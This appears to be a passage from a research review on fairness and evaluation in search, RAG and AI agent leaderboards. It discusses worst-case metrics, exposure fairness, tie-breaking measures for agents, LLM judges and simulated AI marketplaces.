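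The worst query need not come from the worst-served person, and TREC's queries are not linked to users. Someone may get one terrible result in a year of good ones, while speakers of a minority dialect get mediocre results every day that never rank among the worst. Leximin would detect the first case and could miss the second. Rawls was concerned with the prospects of the least advantaged in society, and we learn little about those from a failed search for a recipe. Diaz's recommendation data come closer to identifying the worst-served people because each score belongs to a user, but the user's group is unknown. Testers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting more than one number. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of how to collect people's preferences for training language models, gives separate results for everyone, for the worst-served 10% and for a target group fixed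 in advance.

No rule for combining scores, including leximin, can reveal a failure on a query that is missing from the test. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) grouped the documents in a medical test collection into 326 topics and checked which ones the test queries covered. They found 26 topics that together held 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the queries. One of these, on immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and a single query. Search quality was also lower on the neglected topics, so the average overstated how well the systems performed. The work comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI. It measures coverage by what the collection contains rather than what people ask, so the gap on immune cells matters less if few users search for them.

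### Rare needs behind a common query

Diaz has applied the same idea within a single query, where it avoids some of these problems. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) starts with recall. On average, a third of full papers at the main conference on recommender systems measure recall, but researchers disagree about what it is for. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra interpret it as a guarantee to the most demanding searcher, who needs every relevant document and so has to read as far as the last one.

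Diaz and his coauthors connect recall to fairness by treating a relevant document as one that might be useful to somebody. A doctor searching for studies on statins may already have read some of the ten relevant ones, or may need only the one about kidney disease. A searcher could want any combination of the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible searchers. The paper proves that, for a broad family of metrics, the worst-off searcher is always the one who wants only the lowest-ranked relevant document, so there is no need to check all 1,023. The position of that document therefore measures both recall and how well the ranking serves the worst-off searcher.

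Their method, lexicographic recall or "lexirecall", compares two rankings by the position of the last relevant document, then the second last, and so on. If engine A puts three relevant studies in positions 1, 2 and 60, and engine B puts them in positions 20, 30 and 50, B wins because its last relevant study appears earlier. Most searchers would prefer A, so the authors recommend the method for people who need every relevant document, such as lawyers looking for evidence or doctors reviewing a literature. If an engine never returns a relevant document, the method places that document at the bottom of the collection.

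In tests on search and recommendation data, lexirecall produced far fewer ties than the usual recall metrics. With long lists of results, it also detected more statistically significant differences between systems, but this advantage shrank as the lists got shorter. The method counts how many queries each system wins, which makes significance tests possible and prevents one odd query from deciding the comparison. But counting wins also limits the protection to searchers within each query, because a system can win on most queries and fail badly on the rest. The method depends on assessors having found nearly all the relevant documents, which is rarely true of recommendation data.

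Lexirecall treats every possible searcher alike, however rare. In *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) consider how common each need is. Their example is the query "jaguar". Suppose 51% of searchers mean the car, 49% mean the animal, and there is room for two results. Two pages about cars fully satisfy the first group and do nothing for the second, for an average of 0.51. One page of each kind half-satisfies everyone, for an average of 0.50, so the average favours the car-only list even though it is useless to 49% of searchers.

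Researchers have designed metrics to reward variety in cases like this, usually by scoring the list for each meaning and weighting each score by the meaning's popularity. Takehi and his co-authors prove that for several common metrics this gives exactly the same number as ignoring the meanings. They propose VRisk, which is based on a measure of extreme losses from finance. It measures how far the list falls short of the best possible one for each meaning, then averages the shortfalls over the worst-served fraction of searchers, β. With β at 10%, the mixed list has a VRisk of 0.5, which is better than the car-only list's 1.0.

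They reject a pure worst-case rule because a meaning that one searcher in a million intends could then determine the results for everyone else. For Diaz, this is a sensible move away from strict leximin.

Setting β close to zero brings back the pure worst case, and setting it to 1 brings back the average.

Takehi and colleagues also wrote a program that builds a list by repeatedly adding whichever document lowers VRisk most. They report that in their best case, a Japanese test set with lists of 25 results, it reduced the size of the shortfall among the worst-served 10% by 33%, while average performance dropped by 2%. Across the list lengths they tried, the reduction was generally 20 to 30%, and with some metrics the average fell by as much as 10%. Several established methods for adding variety protected rare meanings no better than a plain relevance ranking.

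The program needs an estimate of how many searchers intend each meaning. The program held up fairly well when the researchers added errors to those estimates, but it cannot protect a meaning that nobody has listed. In the film data, genres stood in for what viewers wanted. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) applies related reasoning to search done for language models. It evaluates methods of adding variety by their worst shortfall across different conditions, because people who run such systems seldom measure which condition applies.

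### The people behind the documents

Rankings also affect the people who create or sell the ranked items. In *Responsible Design of Information Access Systems*, a talk at New York University, Diaz (2022) said that ranking inherently produces unequal results for creators as well as users. Even when two documents are equally good, one has to be placed above the other.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) proposed the principle that items equally relevant to a given need should receive equal attention on average. Suppose that two documents are equally relevant, every searcher sees the first result, and half go on to the second. A fixed order gives one document an exposure of 1 and the other 0.5 in every search. If the engine alternates the order, each gets an average of 0.75. No fixed ranking can satisfy the principle, so an engine has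 to vary its results between searches.

Their metric sums the squared differences between the exposure each document receives and the exposure it would get from an ideal engine, which ranks relevant documents first and shuffles those that are equally relevant. The total is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125, for the fixed order and zero for the alternating order. Alternating helps a searcher who needs the document that the fixed order puts second, since that document's exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and searchers who would be happy with either document lose nothing. The later work on recall proves more generally that an ideal engine that shuffles does at least as well, on average, for its worst-off searcher as any ideal engine with a fixed order.

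Real search engines do not know exactly which documents are relevant, so shuffling also moves some irrelevant ones up. In experiments on the 2004 TREC collection and on film recommendations, Diaz and colleagues found a trade-off between equal exposure and relevance. The trade-off was milder when they shuffled according to the engine's own scores than when they swapped documents blindly. Training a system directly for the new goal improved their summary measure of the trade-off by 3.9%. They also tested equal exposure between groups, but the groups were web pages sorted by number of links, so the experiment provides little evidence about real communities.

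The idea gained some acceptance. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), participants had to submit many rankings for each query, and the organisers scored them on the exposure of the documents' authors. This standard differs from that of Rawls, who would accept a gap that benefits the worst-off. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra place most such measures under strict egalitarianism, which aims to close gaps. Diaz's papers therefore offer several ideas of fairness, and a developer who adopts one has not satisfied the others.

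Generated answers give fewer sources exposure than lists of search results do. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from the top few. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) give the example of a question about running shoes for which documents from four companies are equally relevant. If the model receives only two of them, the answer will probably omit the other two companies, and a fixed ranking will exclude the same two every time.

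Kim and Diaz combined three search methods with four language models into twelve systems and tested them on seven tasks in which a model uses records of a person's past activity, such as academic papers or news articles. They labelled a document useful if giving it to the model improved the model's output. For each request, they drew 100 shuffled rankings, gave the model the top five documents from each, and averaged the quality of the outputs. They repeated this with four degrees of shuffling and compared the results with those from a fixed ranking.

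With mild shuffling, in the band closest to a fixed ranking, quality matched or exceeded the fixed ranking's for eight of the twelve systems on a task with academic papers, and for all twelve on a task with news articles. Most of these gains were too small to be statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that a little fairness did little harm than that it improved the answers. With near-random shuffling, all twelve systems got worse on both tasks, and 21 of those 24 drops were significant. One system's quality fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

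These results may be more favorable to fairness than results from a web search would be. On the news task, 31% of the available documents were useful, a much higher share than in ordinary search, so a document picked at random was often decent. The documents came from individual users' histories rather than from rival sellers like the shoe companies. The language models, from the Flan family, are several generations old and processed only five short documents at a time, far fewer than current models can handle.

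Kim and Diaz also had another model judge whether each document supported the answer, to check which documents the models had used. Fairer search usually led to a fairer spread among the documents used, but not always. With more shuffling, the models drew on fewer of the five documents, and when only a few were helpful, the answers could concentrate on those more than the search results had. An auditor who inspected only the search stage could therefore overestimate how fairly the answers treat their sources. Kim and Diaz also warn that if publishers earn a fee whenever a model draws on their pages, shuffling could also lead to payments for publishers whose pages have nothing to do with the question.

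## What can a leaderboard tell us about language models and agents?

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a shared test. Search researchers have run shared tests for decades, but their method assumes a fixed collection of documents. Anyone can score a later search engine against TREC's stored relevance judgments, because the engine returns documents from the same collection. A chatbot writes a new answer each time and may word it differently, so no stored judgment covers it. In *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, Gienapp, Bevendorff and colleagues (2023) therefore consider the method unsuited to generated answers.

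Testers can still use part of the old method when an answer cites its sources. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) suggests using stored labels for the cited documents, but adds that someone must still check whether the text responds to the request. For example, an answer could cite relevant studies but misreport them.

To avoid the problem, some leaderboards for language models use questions with one short correct answer. Others ask people to vote between two answers, as Chatbot Arena does, or have another language model mark the answers. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program, and they are usually scored on whether they complete the task.

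### Ties between agents

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes. Two agents tie on a task if both complete it or both fail. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026), 75% of comparisons were ties. At that rate, one agent would succeed where the other fails on only about 50 tasks in a 200-task test. Running a single system through a modern benchmark can cost several thousand dollars.

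Many of these ties are between agents that performed differently. For example, one failed agent may have repaired four of five faults while another repaired none, and one successful agent may have needed ten times as many steps as another.

Diaz took his remedy from earlier work on search. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (Diaz and Ferraro, 2022) compares two rankings directly, without scoring each one first. In its method, recall-paired preference, one imagined searcher wants a single relevant document, another wants two, and so on up to all of them. Each prefers the engine that lets them stop sooner. If engine A places the three relevant studies in positions 1, 2 and 60, and engine B places them in positions 20, 30 and 50, lexirecall favours B. Recall-paired preference favours A by two to one, because the searchers who want one or two studies prefer A and the one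 who wants all three prefers B.

On the 2004 TREC collection, this method found statistically significant differences in 63% of the pairs of runs, compared with 55% for the best of three standard metrics. It beat all three metrics on 15 of 16 test sets. Diaz and Ferraro acknowledge that a measure isn't good just because it can tell systems apart.

In the version for agents, progress through a task replaces relevant documents. An agent earns credit between 0 and 1 as it completes parts of the task, and g(R) is the first step at which its credit is at least R. If its credit never reaches R, g(R) is infinite.

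Lexicographic return first compares how quickly two agents reach full credit. If only one reaches it, that agent wins, and if both do, the faster one wins. If they tie, for instance because both failed, the method finds the highest amount of credit that one agent reached before the other, and that agent wins.

Return-paired preference compares the agents at every level of credit and adds up the results:

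Δ = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × sgn[g′(R_k) − g(R_k)]

The levels R_k are 0, 1 and every level that either agent reached. The function g describes the first agent and g′ the second, and sgn is 1 if the first agent reached the level sooner, −1 if later and 0 if they tied. Each agent gets credit for the portion of the task on which it was ahead. Diaz also proposes interval-paired preference, which compares how long the agents took to get from each level to the next.

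He tested these measures on five families of benchmarks. In the table, a measure distinguishes two models if the difference between them on that measure is statistically significant after a correction for the number of model pairs.

| Benchmark family | Ties on success rate | Ties on return-paired preference | Pairs told apart by success rate | Pairs told apart by return-paired preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
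| AgentBoard (games, web shopping and other interactive tasks) | 79% | 35% | 59% | 72% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 81% | 35% | 74% | 82% |
| OpenHands Index (mostly programming) | 75% | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| TALES (text adventures) | 84% | 23% | 28% | 80% |
| Diaz's own set of simple grid worlds | 56% | 45% | 76% | 80% |
| Average | 75% | 35% | 58% | 78% |

Text adventures account for much of the average gain. Without them, the share of pairs separated rises from 66% to 78%. A simpler change, scoring each agent by its final partial credit and ignoring time, also produces most of the gain and separates 73% of pairs across the five families. Timing matters most on the programming benchmarks, which recorded no partial credit, so the whole gain there comes from counting steps.

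Using the whole record of what agents did may matter more than comparing them directly. An older kind of score, which gives less credit for later progress, had about as few ties as Diaz's measures and distinguished 79% of pairs. Its drawback is that somebody has to decide how fast the credit shrinks.

Breaking ties is useless if the resulting differences are only due to chance. Diaz checked for this by treating two attempts by the same model at each text adventure as the work of different models. None of the measures, including success rate, found a significant difference. He also programmed grid-world agents that knew the best route and made them move at random with increasing frequency, which produced 20 versions in a known order of quality. Success rate put 13% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for return-paired preference. This second test favours measures that count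 time, because the random moves mostly slowed the agents without making them fail. Diaz says the results still need to be confirmed on real agents.

### What counts as being ahead

The new measures discard less information than success rate, but they also build in judgments about what matters. Suppose one agent gets halfway through a task at step 2 and stops, while another gets halfway at step 4 and finishes at step 10. Each agent was ahead for half of the task, so return-paired preference scores them as tied. Success rate and lexicographic return both rank the agent that finished higher. A tie might be reasonable if the task is to gather useful references, because getting half of them early is useful. It would make less sense if the task is to book a flight, because only the second agent booked one.

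Diaz recommends return-paired preference when the total gain matters and no part of the task is worth more than another. Lexicographic return suits testers who want to stay close to success rate. Whoever chooses between them therefore has to decide what a half-finished task is worth to the person who asked for it.

One of his own examples shows how much depends on this. Two agents attempt five tasks:

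| Task | Steps taken by agent A | Steps taken by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | fails |

A has a higher success rate than B and a lower average time on the tasks it completed, 7.2 steps against 7.75. Diaz says it is wrong to conclude from this that A is better on both counts, because B was faster on four of the five tasks. He is right that the two averages hide B's speed. But B was only one step faster on each of those four tasks, and it failed the fifth, which A completed in one step. Counting B as the winner gives saving one step the same weight as completing a task. A would rank first under a worst-case rule such as leximin, and most people who needed the fifth task done would also choose A.

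Diaz himself lists related limitations. Partial credit has to reflect real progress, and speed may not be desirable in some settings. For example, an agent that asks permission before deleting a user's files takes an extra step, so it would lose to one that deletes them immediately.

The same issue affects his explanation of benchmark saturation, the point at which the best systems all score so well that a test no longer separates them. Diaz argues that the measure may be at fault as well as the usual suspect, questions that are too easy. Success rate stops separating systems when nearly all of them pass, while return-paired preference still can. But once every agent passes, it separates them by speed. A benchmark that tested whether agents could repair software then becomes a test of how fast they repair it, which may matter a lot to a company that pays for each step but very little to the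 person waiting for a working program.

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), search researchers who mostly work at Microsoft, approach saturation differently in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. They distinguish a system's apparent effectiveness, its score, from its actual effectiveness, which is close to the distinction Diaz and Madaio draw between μ and μ\*. When scores approach the maximum but users are still dissatisfied, Thomas and colleagues recommend changing the evaluation to better match what users want. Scores then fall, and developers again have something worthwhile to aim at. By this standard, a more sensitive measure is an improvement only if the differences it detects are ones that users care about.

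### A metric that works for some systems

A leaderboard usually applies one metric to every system, from the weakest to the strongest. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) found that a metric's accuracy changes with the context, which is a problem for this practice. They paired each system output with a deliberately worsened version, for instance one with a word dropped, and measured a metric's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it scored the original higher. They call this local metric accuracy when the pairs all come from one context, such as the output of a single system.

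An invented example in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* shows why it could matter:

| Where the metric is used | Accuracy of metric A | Accuracy of metric B | Accuracy of metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metrics A and B look equally good on average, but B would be safer for a tester who doesn't know the context in advance. Someone who works only in context Z should choose C, even though it has the worst average.

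For the real tests, they used more than 150,000 translations from 62 systems, more than 33,000 transcripts from six speech-recognition models, and film recommendations from 21 algorithms. The variation in accuracy was statistically significant for every metric. The ranking of the metrics stayed much the same across speech-recognition models, but it changed in translation and recommendation, where the best metric for one system was not always the best for another. Deviyani and Diaz attribute this difference to the task, since a recording usually has one correct transcript, while a sentence can have several good translations.

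They also found that translation metrics were worse at detecting damage to poor translations than to good ones. A team building a translation system for a language with little training data might therefore need one metric while the system's translations are still poor and another once they improve.

Statistical significance is weak evidence that these differences are large, because a sample of this size can reveal very small ones. The method also assumes that the altered output is worse. In one of the paper's examples, a language model told to degrade "John said he did not like the cake she baked" produced "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", which is hardly worse. Deviyani and Diaz concede that they cannot guarantee that quality always drops. Thomas and colleagues have also deliberately degraded systems at Microsoft, for example by weakening the spelling correction in web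 search. They consider this a sound test when the goal is clear, such as putting newer stories first, but warn that it is weaker evidence about subjective qualities like relevance.

### Who marks the answers?

When an answer has no fixed correct form, many leaderboards use a language model as the judge. The judge follows a rubric, which lists the criteria and explains what each score means. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, including Diaz, measured how changes to the rubric affect agreement between human and AI judges. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 judge student essays and responses to written instructions, and reported agreement as Kendall's tau, where 1 means complete agreement.

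When GPT-4o gave each response to an instruction one overall score, its agreement with human experts was 0.54. Asking it a set of yes-or-no questions all at once instead reduced agreement to 0.17, because the model tended to answer yes to everything. Asking each question separately raised it to 0.46. For essays, giving GPT-4o examples and background and asking about each criterion separately raised its agreement on word choice from 0.44 to 0.55. But when Llama was already judging each criterion separately, adding the examples and background reduced its agreement on word choice from 0.55 to 0.51. A rubric that works for one judge may therefore not work for another. Both models are now several generations old.

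An AI judge can also be very consistent without agreeing with people. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with its scores on separate criteria at 0.84, while the corresponding human scores agreed at 0.59, though those came from different people. Similarly, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the rubric without using human labels made several AI judges agree more with one another, but not with humans.

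Developers can exploit an AI judge if they know how it works. Thomas and colleagues describe a case from TREC 2024. Clarke and Dietz, who knew which AI tool would do the scoring, submitted a system that reordered its results using that tool's judgments, and it scored well.

Thomas and colleagues still oppose a ban on AI judges. Most human assessors are also outsiders who guess what a searcher wanted, and they make mistakes and take shortcuts. A disagreement between a human and an AI judge therefore doesn't show which is wrong. To find out, testers have to compare both with the verdict of someone who had the question and knows the subject. The same problem limits what Huynh and colleagues' results prove, since they measure agreement with hired raters rather than with the people an essay or answer was for.

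### Does a high rank predict use?

Even a perfectly graded benchmark tests each system alone, while people choose among several and remember which ones disappointed them. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), Kim, Salemi and colleagues, again including Diaz, propose testing systems as competitors. They gave seven language models 500 factual questions and ranked them by a score that combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct.

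They then simulated ten users. At each step, five users received a question and each chose a model, usually one they had come to prefer but occasionally another. Each then updated their preference according to whether the answer was correct. The users chose among six models for the first 100 steps and among all seven for the next 100.

Qwen3 led the benchmark with a score of 60 out of 100. If the models divided the market in proportion to their scores, Qwen3 would get 29% of the questions. When it entered late, it got 36%. When it was there from the start and a weaker model, DeepSeek V3.2, entered late, Qwen3 got 58% of the questions after that entry. DeepSeek got 12%, close to its proportional share of 13%.

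Kim and colleagues conclude that competition changes outcomes in ways that a static test cannot reveal. Their experiment supports this more clearly for a model's market share than for its rank. Qwen3 came first and Kimi K2.5 second on the benchmark and in both market scenarios, and only lower-ranked models changed places. There is also little reason to expect market shares to be proportional to benchmark scores. If users can learn which model is most accurate, they should give it more than a proportional share of their questions, and perhaps nearly all of them.

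The reported shares also appear to come from a single run of each scenario, and with only ten users, a few lucky early answers could have changed them. Kim and colleagues present the simulation as a minimal illustration and say that such simulations need validation, for instance by checking whether simulated rankings match real download figures, or whether a language model loses users when researchers make it slower.

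Market share is also a doubtful definition of success. The simulated users always learn whether an answer was correct, but real people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may go back to a chatbot that is confidently wrong. Market share also depends on price, advertising and which product comes installed on a phone, so a company could raise it without improving its answers.

Kim and colleagues intend market measures to supplement accuracy. They also propose measuring how many users stay with a model after trying it, which could reveal a specialist system that serves a few people very well. Other measures describe the whole market, such as how far a few models dominate it. Kim and colleagues say these mainly reflect the interests of platform owners and of the services that direct questions to models. Users have an interest in competition too, but the simulation doesn't measure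 whether they end up better off in a concentrated market.

### The case for leaderboards

Shared tests are still necessary, because nobody could compare results if every developer chose its own questions and scoring. Thomas and colleagues, who are critical of how researchers evaluate search, credit the habit of trying to beat a known system on a common test with "unequivocal improvement", and say that leaderboards encourage it. They also describe a shared test that misled researchers. In the early years of TREC's web track, several teams concluded that links between pages did little to improve search. Links are in fact extremely useful, but the test's tasks did not resemble what people do on the web, and the remedy was a more realistic test.

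Harder and more realistic tasks can also deal with saturation, without any change to pass-or-fail scoring. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Pass-or-fail scoring was enough to detect a change of that size, and scores still have room to rise. It is less useful for choosing between the next two models in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. A record of how far each agent got on the projects it failed could help a buyer choose between them, if a partly finished project is worth something to the client.
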